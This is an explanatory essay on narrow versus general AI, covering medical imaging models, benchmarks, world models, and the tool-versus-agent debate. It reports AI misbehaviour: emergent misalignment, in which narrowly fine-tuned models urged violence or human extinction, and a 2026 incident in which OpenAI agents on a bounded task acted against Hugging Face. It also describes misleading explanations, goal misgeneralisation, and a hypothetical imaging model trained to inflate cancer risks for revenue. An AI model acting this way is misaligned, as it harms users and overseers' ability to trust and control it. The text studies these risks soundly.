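MedGemma 1.5's performance is rather mixed. It answers about 61% of yes-or-no questions about CT scans correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its developers don't intend it for clinical use without further training, and it doesn't order scans or decide on treatment.

Each new imaging skill had its own training data. The developers added 282,963 CT examinations, 167,674 MRI examinations and 335,825 microscope slides, and used separate models trained on each of these as teachers. They reused the previous version's image encoder without retraining it. Because this encoder accepts only flat colour pictures, they cut each CT scan into at most 85 slices and used red, green and blue for three ranges of tissue density. The model can read a kind of scan its encoder wasn't designed for only because engineers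 converted the scan into a form the encoder accepts.

As MedGemma became broader, its score on an older set of questions about medical images fell from 72.3 to 59.8. Sellergren and colleagues call such losses minor and link them to the model becoming more of a medical generalist. The test scores answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, so some of the drop may reflect a change in phrasing.

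Harrison.ai's earlier products look for a fixed list of findings, but *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that drafts whole reports. The model takes account of a patient's history and earlier images. It covers mammograms and X-rays of the chest, limbs, spine, abdomen and pelvis, but not CT or MRI. The company trained it on about 6.5 million examinations and kept the training close to radiology to avoid using the model's capacity for general breadth. No regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

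### Specialists against general models

General-purpose models were poor at radiology in the summer of 2025. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and asked radiologists, trainees and AI models for the single most specific diagnosis. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. By November, the same team had reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases, or 57% when it had more time to reason.

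The 2026 version has 200 cases and also tests whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right would score 400, while one that answers half the cases correctly with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,000.

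Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro made nearly as many correct diagnoses as the radiologists. Models built specifically for medicine did badly because they gave a diagnosis in nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is the best candidate for an exception. Mall and colleagues built a mock version of the British exam for radiologists, with 16 papers of 25 abnormal X-rays each. The model passed half of the papers, and a version that can consult its developer's other models passed 62.5%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. But the developer designed the test and ran it with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off and Opus 4.7's answers capped at 100 tokens, which is well under 100 words. Those settings are a handicap on an exam that asks for written findings. On multiple-choice diagnosis questions,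 where answers are short, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored only 82.0% to GPT-5.4's 77.6%. GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling left from right.

The evidence for specialists is stronger on tasks that depend on seeing small details. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* that GPT-5 answered 52–64% of mammography questions correctly, whereas specialised systems exceed 80%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may have closed some of the gap. *Super-Generalist* (2026), which proposes building specialist knowledge into a general medical model, also ranks generalist medical models below specialists at finding and outlining lesions.

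#### Does medical training help a general model?

Many "medical" models are general models trained further on medical data, and it isn't clear how much this training improves their ability to recognise what an image shows. Sellergren and colleagues at Google report that MedGemma 1.5 beat Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same size, on every imaging task they compared. But *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), which tests whether models make things up about medical images, found that Qwen3-VL did better than a MedGemma model of the same size on every type of image. The Google team had tuned the wording of its questions to suit MedGemma, and many of its tests used data similar to MedGemma's training data. Medical training may therefore help most with familiar kinds of questions.

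Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested perception more directly in *CheXpercept*. They asked 14 models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular lesion, whether an outline drawn around it was accurate, how to correct the outline, and where and how extensive the lesion was. Most models did reasonably well on the first question, but accuracy fell sharply on the later ones. Medical models had almost no advantage over general ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that medical training mostly teaches models the usual patterns of medical text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), which included text-only models as controls, raises a similar doubt in its title. A model that gets the right answer from the wording of the question has learned a shortcut, much as Zech's detectors did when they relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

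*Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), the paper most directly relevant to this question, compared leading general models with smaller ones trained to judge whether medical images line up correctly. The smaller models matched or beat the general ones at this task, but the training that improved them also made them narrower, so they carried over less well to different tasks.

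### Growing broader and being overtaken

Specialisation has turned out to be a temporary advantage in programming as well as radiology. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI described a system it had built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and wrote procedures for splitting up problems, generating thousands of candidate programs and choosing which to submit. The system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Without those procedures, OpenAI's later general model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal. It had learned to check its own programs by writing simpler ones and comparing the results.

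OpenAI ran this comparison itself, after the contest, and the specialised system was a modified general model. The comparison is still a clear case of a general model making hand-built specialisation unnecessary. The specialised system did not become more general.

The same distinction applies to medicine, although a specialist model that has broadened and a general model applied to medicine can both end up drafting chest X-ray reports. MedGemma has become broader within medicine, one dataset at a time, but learning to read MRI scans has not prepared it for any task outside medicine. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed difficult scans, but it could also do a great many other things because its training data was broad.

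The broadest medical systems are mostly general models that developers have adapted to medicine, rather than classifiers that have become more general. Harrison.ai built its report writer by training a new model that started from a language model, instead of extending its older detectors. MedGemma likewise started as Gemma 3, a general model.

General models can replace specialist models much faster than specialist models can become general. The best general model's score on Radiology's Last Exam rose from 30% to 51% in about three months. But hospitals have a reason to keep specialist models as long as they remain better at spotting small lesions.

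### What American regulators have authorised

Almost all the AI that American hospitals can buy as a medical device is still narrow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, reports that the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and that the most recent authorisation was on 29 June. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The FDA warns that the list isn't comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

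None of these devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says only that the FDA "does not appear" to have authorised a generative device. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate them.

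But a foundation model doesn't have to be generative. It can supply features to a classifier whose only output is an alert. Mall and colleagues include CARE, from the radiology software company Aidoc, in their survey of imaging foundation models, and IntuitionLabs names CARE among the landmark devices on the FDA's list. So at least one foundation model seems to have reached the market in some form.

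The authorisation process also keeps devices narrow. Most makers have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, including in its intended use. A company with a broad model would therefore apply for particular uses, such as flagging one condition on a CT scan. Its entry on the list would look much like an ordinary detector's. The FDA has said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

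## Can training on a narrow task produce general ability?

The recommenders and medical models with the widest abilities mostly inherited them from language models, which had no earlier models to inherit from. Developers trained language models on one task, predicting the next word of a text, and got models that could translate, write programs and explain tax law. If one narrow task can produce general ability, another might too, perhaps even marking nodules on scans. This is the best argument against a categorical gap between narrow AI systems and a colonising intelligence, but its strength depends on exactly how the training was narrow.

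### Narrow objectives, data and outputs

An objective is narrow if it rewards only one kind of success, and training data are narrow if they all come from one kind of situation. An action space is narrow if the system's outputs can have only a few kinds of effect.

| System | Objective | Training data | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule detector | agree with radiologists | chest scans | marks on a scan |
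| AlphaZero playing chess | win | its own games | legal moves |
| Language model | predict the next word | text on almost every subject | any text, including commands |
| Veo 3, Google's video generator | restore videos from noisy versions | videos of almost anything | any short video |

All four objectives are narrow, but the language model and Veo 3 learned from broad data. Their outputs are also less limited than they look. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of perhaps 100,000, but a few hundred tokens can form a contract or a computer program.

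### Why predicting words takes other skills

For each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1.

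Most of the early progress in predicting the next token comes from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. But some tokens are hard to predict without other skills. The text after "17 + 26 =" is usually 43, and the text after a French sentence may be its English translation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to the right answer to a sum before it learns to add, and 90% afterwards. Its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, the average loss falls by only 0.00045, but over hundreds of billions of tokens even a gain that small can affect the weights.

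A method for adding three-digit numbers takes up less room in the model's weights than memorised sums, and it also works on new sums. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, most of which the model will rarely or never see, and the same weights have to hold everything else it learns. An ability that helps with many kinds of text, such as keeping track of who knows what, is even more useful.

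A user can then state a new task in the same form as the training data, so nobody has to attach a new output or collect labels, as a developer would have to do to make a pneumonia detector estimate age. This account is plausible, but nobody can work out from the formula which skills a particular model will learn.

OpenAI's GPT-2 showed the effect weakly in 2019. It was trained on about eight million web pages and would attempt translations, or a summary if a user typed "TL;DR:" after an article, but it did both poorly. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger. Given some examples in the prompt, it answered about 80% of three-digit additions correctly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, though developers now also train their leading models on tasks with checkable answers.

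### A video generator on tasks nobody trained it for

Language might be a special case, since people have written about nearly everything they do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Veo 3, a video model. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, without any extra training, and analysed 18,384 of the resulting videos. They tried 62 tasks, from colouring a photograph to showing how to roll a burrito, 12 times each and judged the results by eye. They measured performance on seven more tasks.

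When prompted to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 showed the right number in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, did about as well as chance. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. It scored 0.77 at tracing the edges in a photograph, while the best specialised system scores 0.90.

These figures count the best of ten attempts, so a model that solved each maze on one attempt in seven would still score about 78%. Results also depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, scores for the best and worst wordings differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random ones. Veo 3 did worse than guessing on visual analogies that required it to reflect or rotate an object, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

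Some of the successes may be due to a language model rather than the video model. Google's software passes each instruction through a language model first, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudokus. For the mazes and symmetry tasks, they found that a separate language model couldn't reliably work out the answer from the image.

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own. Veo 3 could often find an object and keep its details consistent, but it had trouble with objects that were small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Wiedemer and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Veo, respond to this sort of criticism by pointing out that GPT-3 also performed well below specialised models on many tasks. That doesn't show that video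 models will improve as language models did. The results do show that training on a narrow objective outside text can produce at least a weak form of broad ability.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

Other systems have become extremely good at a narrow task without becoming general. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The model predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

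Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a single law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the rest. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

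Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where models learned only as much about the board as the training task required. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. But when the researchers trained them to draw the board, they often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure partly to how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each one a separate code, so the model had to learn which intervals were close together, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training. Their model learned to describe each orbit by the shape of its ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

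It represented the forces almost exactly only when they also limited it to the two most recent positions. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, which needs only a planet's position and velocity. But a model given 100 positions fitted ellipses instead and predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that model. The study shows that this type of network can learn the law, but that improving its predictions doesn't necessarily lead it to do so.

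#### Go, chess and proteins

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs in each. The same procedure worked for all three games, but each needed its own network, and getting better at chess did not teach the chess network to play Go.

Being superhuman at Go doesn't even guarantee sound play in all Go positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games. The opponent lured KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and beat top programs with it. KataGo had learned mostly from its own games, where such rings presumably almost never occur.

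In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. AlphaFold 3 can also predict structures that include DNA and drug molecules, because its developers added these to the training data. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) altered proteins so that a molecule should no longer bind to them, and found that AlphaFold 3 and similar models often still placed the molecule in its original binding position. This suggests that the models rely partly on patterns in their training data instead of the physics of binding.

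### What text and video have that orbits lack

A large collection of text is more varied than a set of orbits or games of Go. It includes recipes, proofs, arguments and bug reports, and no shortcut works for all of them. Every orbit follows from the same law and every game of Go from the same rules, so more of them can make a system more accurate without giving it a new kind of problem. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to roughly 10 billion tokens, about half as many as in the orbit data, and AlphaZero could play as many games as its developers were willing to pay for.

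Models that work with text or video can also be asked to do new tasks. A Go network takes in a board and returns a move, so nobody could ask it for military advice even if it had learned something about encirclement that would help a commander. Veo 3 takes written instructions, so some of its flexibility may come from language too.

A nodule detector has neither advantage, so language models are not evidence that training it could produce general ability. But developers went from building such detectors to building language models without a new theory of intelligence. A company that can build a detector already understands the basic method behind a general model, even if it lacks the money and text to train one.

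### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

A colonising intelligence would need to predict the results of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have this ability, even if nobody designed them to plan, though the orbit study might suggest that training won't reliably produce it.

The theorem has strict conditions. The environment has a finite number of states and unchanging rules, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions available, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. It accepts goals made up of several steps, such as fetching a key, then opening a door, then switching on a light. For every goal with up to n steps, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

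Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. An observer who sees only what the agent chooses can then work out an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5), the error could be as large as 1 for n = 2, which would make the estimate worthless. The error is at most 0.1 for n = 101 and at most 0.01 for n = 10,001. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore have learned its environment accurately if it can manage very long sequences.

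In the proof, an observer gives the agent choices between goals. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The observer lets the agent choose whether to aim for the door to open at most 20 times in the next 100 presses, or more than 20 times. If a competent agent chooses the second goal, the button probably works more than 20% of the time. The observer can estimate the probability that a press opens the door by changing the threshold and noting where the agent switches goals.

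None of this applies to an agent that looks only one step ahead. If one button opens the door 90% of the time and another 20%, such an agent only has to pick the better one, and it would behave the same if the figures were 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a feed ranker that considers only the next click. It also doesn't conflict with the orbit study, whose model predicted positions but didn't choose actions. A short-sighted system may still contain a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

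The theorem also assumes an agent that is already good at many goals, so it can't show that narrow training will produce one. But the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and an agent that learned those could in principle have all the knowledge it needs for every other goal in the same environment. That environment may be tiny. In the experiments it had 20 states and 5 actions, and an agent that had mastered it would know nothing about anything outside it.

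The experiments suggest that the result is fairly robust. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the world models recovered from them still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment, as all real agents do. Neither proof shows that an agent uses its world model to plan.

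### Can training produce a model that searches?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that ordinary training could produce a network that uses what it knows to compare possible actions and pick the one that best serves a goal. Training searches through possible settings of the weights for those that score well. It usually finds a collection of rules of thumb. But if the tasks are varied enough, a single search procedure may be simpler than a separate rule for every case, just as a method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of solved mazes.

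Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned about the goal of that inner search. Training selects for good results on the training tasks, and a network could get these while searching for something that merely tends to accompany success. Its behaviour would look right until a case arose in which the two no longer occurred together.

When they wrote this, they had little evidence that trained networks search at all, but some has since appeared. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, purely by trial and error. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and they could make it follow a different plan by altering that activity. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents moves it predicts for two turns later. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku,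 when writing a rhyming couplet, often chooses the rhyme before it begins the second line.

In each case the plan stayed within the task. The chess network looks ahead only in chess, so learned search doesn't make a system general. A nodule detector has little use for search, because its marks don't lead to further choices. General models now often search visibly, writing out an approach, testing it and trying another. It is harder to establish what these models are ultimately searching for.

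### When narrow training spreads

Narrow training can have broad effects on a model that is already general. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the new model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued that AI should wipe out humanity. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment".

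Jeremiah Giordani recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on secure code, used as a control, had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The model evidently responded to what the answers implied about whoever was giving them, and not just to the flaws in the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. The researchers then separated the models' internal activity into features and found one, which they named the "toxic persona", that was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced similar misbehaviour, and weakening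 it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples undid the effect of the insecure code.

These personas seem to come from the original broad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) traced such features in open models to web pages about villains and domination. They made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single features. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A nodule detector trained on wrong marks would only get worse at finding nodules, because it has never learned any personas.

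The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items. On Betley's eight questions, insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00. But the broader test did find a change. It measures each shift as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

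Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Training on insecure code produced an average Δ of 0.18 for discriminatory answers, which would take a model from giving them 10% of the time to about 26%. Across all datasets and behaviours, the average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's score may be low because the training method reached only part of its network.

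*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model at once, but mainly because the good and bad answers differed in length. The controls make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artefact, but a rate measured on one model and one set of questions is weak evidence about others.

### Do abilities spread further than good behaviour?

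In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside their training conditions, but that their alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The usual reason for expecting it is that experience corrects an AI's mistakes about facts but not its mistakes about values. An AI that misunderstands locks will fail to open doors and can learn from that, but one that wants the wrong thing may open every door it tries and so get no sign that its goals are wrong.

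Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Its skills carried over to the new levels, but the goal its designers intended did not.

Steven Byrnes sets out the opposite case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. Recognising a good outcome, such as a cured patient, is often easier than bringing one about, so a model might learn what people value long before it can do much to achieve it. Language models do seem to have gained a good grasp of human values from their training text. But the toxic persona came from the same kind of text, and a model can know what people value without acting on it.

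Emergent misalignment partly supports both sides. A few thousand narrow examples undid careful safety training, but a few hundred harmless ones restored its effects, so good behaviour can also spread from a small amount of training. Neither result shows whether abilities would spread beyond a narrow task, because the training was meant to change the models' behaviour, not to make them more capable.

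Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the disagreement is partly about how much people will supervise the AI. If they check its work and correct what they dislike, it also gets feedback on its mistakes about values. If it works alone for long periods, most of its feedback is about whether its plans succeeded.

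## Do narrow tools stay tools when they are built into agents?

An AI is easiest to supervise if it never acts without a person. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI this way. He was reviewing a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, and he complained that it neglected the difference between tools and agents.

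Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then displays that action along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so he expected even a very general AI to work as a tool by default.

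Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the group, replied that plenty of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also doubted that showing people a plan would make it safe, because they often can't judge it. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations, and nobody can tell by reading a DNA sequence whether the resulting protein will cure cancer. Designers could reward the AI for explanations that people accept, but it might then learn to give explanations that are convincing but wrong.

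Karnofsky and Yudkowsky have both turned out to be partly right. Early chatbots were very broad but only wrote text, which fits Karnofsky's view that generality doesn't require agency. Yudkowsky had listed understanding what a user wants among the parts nobody knew how to build, but language models now do it fairly well. However, companies train these models partly on people's ratings, and raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's two steps also proved easy to join, since scaffolding can turn a chatbot into an agent.

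### When looking for an answer involves acting

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a tool could become dangerous while still working out its answer. Suppose a programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may first plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use the available computers. One effective plan might begin by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, since programmers could more easily see what criteria determine its output.

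The danger of such a plan depends on what the software can do before it answers. If the software runs on one computer with no outside connection and prints a single answer, a plan to rent servers is carried out only if a person follows it, so Karnofsky's separation works. But a modern chatbot may search the web and run programs before it answers a hard question, so his first step can now include actions.

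In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been given a bounded evaluation task acted against an outside company, Hugging Face. The agents were general systems, and the narrowness of the task did not limit what they would do to complete it. The incident is not evidence about narrow systems, because a nodule detector could not have done the same whatever task it was given.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

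Gwern's 2016 essay, later expanded, argues that tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer. One reason is speed. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare a purchase and a person takes another five to check it. Making the AI instantaneous would only double the speed of the process. If the AI's share falls to 30 seconds, the person accounts for 91% of the total time, so a company that wants to go faster has to remove the person.

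Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In tournaments where chess players could consult programs, human judgement added to the programs' strength until around 2007. After that, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern also cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning. The project's lead researcher called this change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

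The pressure to adopt agents is real, but it doesn't always lead to their adoption. Radiologists in the MASAI trial still read every mammogram, although the software had reduced their workload. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents. Both matter much more in a hospital than on a video site.

#### Does acting make an AI more intelligent?

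Gwern also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be better at tool tasks such as classification and prediction, because an AI that can choose its own data needs less of it. As a toy example, suppose all nodules above a certain size are cancerous and all smaller ones are harmless, and a learner has to find the dividing line. To locate it to within a thousandth of the possible range, the learner needs roughly 1,000 labelled nodules of random sizes. If it can choose which size to ask about next, each answer halves the remaining range, so about ten questions are enough.

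The Go program AlphaGo improved in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that people had never reached. Human records leave gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on those records may respond badly to such mistakes. Self-play leaves gaps too, as KataGo's losses to the encircling trick showed.

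A short proof supports this argument. An agent can always choose to only report, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares only how well the two perform, not what happens when they go wrong.

The argument also counts many things as actions, including concentrating on one part of an image, computing for longer on a hard case and choosing the next training example. All of these could make a nodule detector more accurate, but its output would still be marks on a scan. Such gains show that a learner benefits from making choices, but not that it has to send emails or spend money. Language models acquired most of their breadth from existing text, but reinforcement learning has since improved their ability to program, so Gwern was right about part of the process.

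### Many services and no central agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the assumption, common in this debate, that very advanced AI would resemble a single mind with goals. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do almost anything a superintelligent agent could, without all serving the goals of a central agent. Agents might be among the products, but progress in AI would not depend on them.

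Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt this. A modern economy contains so many tasks that writing special software for each would take a very long time, and many tasks would change before anyone had finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a large advantage. Drexler answers that people can also automate the writing of new software, and so produce a specialised program whenever someone needs one.

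Companies have built systems that combine the two pictures. An AI can now use a great many separate services, as Drexler expected, and AI systems help to write them. But a single general-purpose model often decides which service to use, and for what.

A collection of AI systems might not be limited in what it could do just because it had no central agent. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. If Drexler is right, the requirements for spreading could be distributed among many systems, so it is a mistake to look for one system that has them all.

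### An imaging model inside an agent

Suppose a clinic connects a general-purpose agent to three narrow services. An imaging model marks spots on a chest scan and gives each a probability. A scheduling service lists free appointments and books them, and a payment service charges patients' cards. A patient asks the agent to check a new scan and, if a second scan is needed, to book one for no more than £250 before the patient's trip on the 20th.

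The agent sends the scan to the imaging model, which marks one spot and gives it a 30% chance of being cancer. The clinic's instructions call for a second scan above 20%, so the agent requests appointments from the scheduling service, which returns three: the 14th for £310, the 18th for £240 and the 23rd for £190. The agent books the 18th, charges £240 through the payment service, and writes to the patient.

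None of the three services could do another's job. The agent's breadth of understanding comes from the general model, which can interpret the request and turn one service's output into the next one's input. Its breadth of action comes from the services, so if the clinic added one that ordered medicines, the agent could do more without any change to the model or the other services. The agent plans in a loop, in which the scaffolding returns each result to the model and the model chooses the next step. The goal came from the patient and the clinic. The agent works from a written version of that goal, and the model's training affects how the agent interprets it.

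A programmer could replace the general model with a fixed script that books the first appointment whenever the probability is above 20%. No part of the system would then be general. The programmer would have done all the planning in advance, and the script would book this patient the scan on the 14th even though it is over budget. Connecting narrow services can therefore give a system more ways to act without enabling it to handle a new kind of request.

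The imaging model has not changed in kind. It would return the same 30% for this scan whether a radiologist or an agent received the result, and it has no information about the appointment or the money. The agent could plan as before if the clinic replaced the imaging model with a rival's detector, but without the general model the three services would wait for input. However, a false mark, which used to waste a little of a radiologist's time, can now cost a patient £240 before anyone has looked at the scan.

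Retraining could change the imaging model in a way that connecting it did not. If the clinic retrained it to maximise income from the whole system, the model would learn to exaggerate borderline cases. For example, a spot with an 18% chance of being cancer earns the clinic nothing if the model reports 18%, but £240 if it reports 21%. The model would still process only scans, but its training would now reward it for what its outputs cause people and other software to do, just as training on long-run clicks rewards a recommender for how its recommendations affect users' behaviour.

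### What tools do agents use?

Developers already connect agents to services like these on a large scale. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool here is a function that an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Developers bundle the tools into packages called servers, of which Stein found 19,388.

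He had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the tools by what they do and by where they operate. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Narrow-purpose tools give access to a constrained environment, such as one company's database, while general-purpose tools give access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web or a computer's desktop.

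| | Narrow-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | search for tickets on Ticketmaster | search the internet |
| Reasoning | work through biomedical research questions | check any website for accessibility |
| Action | send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | operate a computer with mouse clicks |

A tool can be "narrow" in this sense and still do harm. A tool that sends cryptocurrency counts as narrow even though its payments may be irreversible, while a web search, which only reads information, counts as general. All three of the clinic's services would count as narrow.

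The classification of tools as narrow or general was not very reliable. Six experts labelled 100 servers each and agreed with Claude 72% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.3. Claude labelled about 21% of all servers general-purpose, so labelling every server narrow would have matched its labels about 79% of the time. Agreement was higher on the perception, reasoning and action labels, at 81% with a kappa of 0.7.

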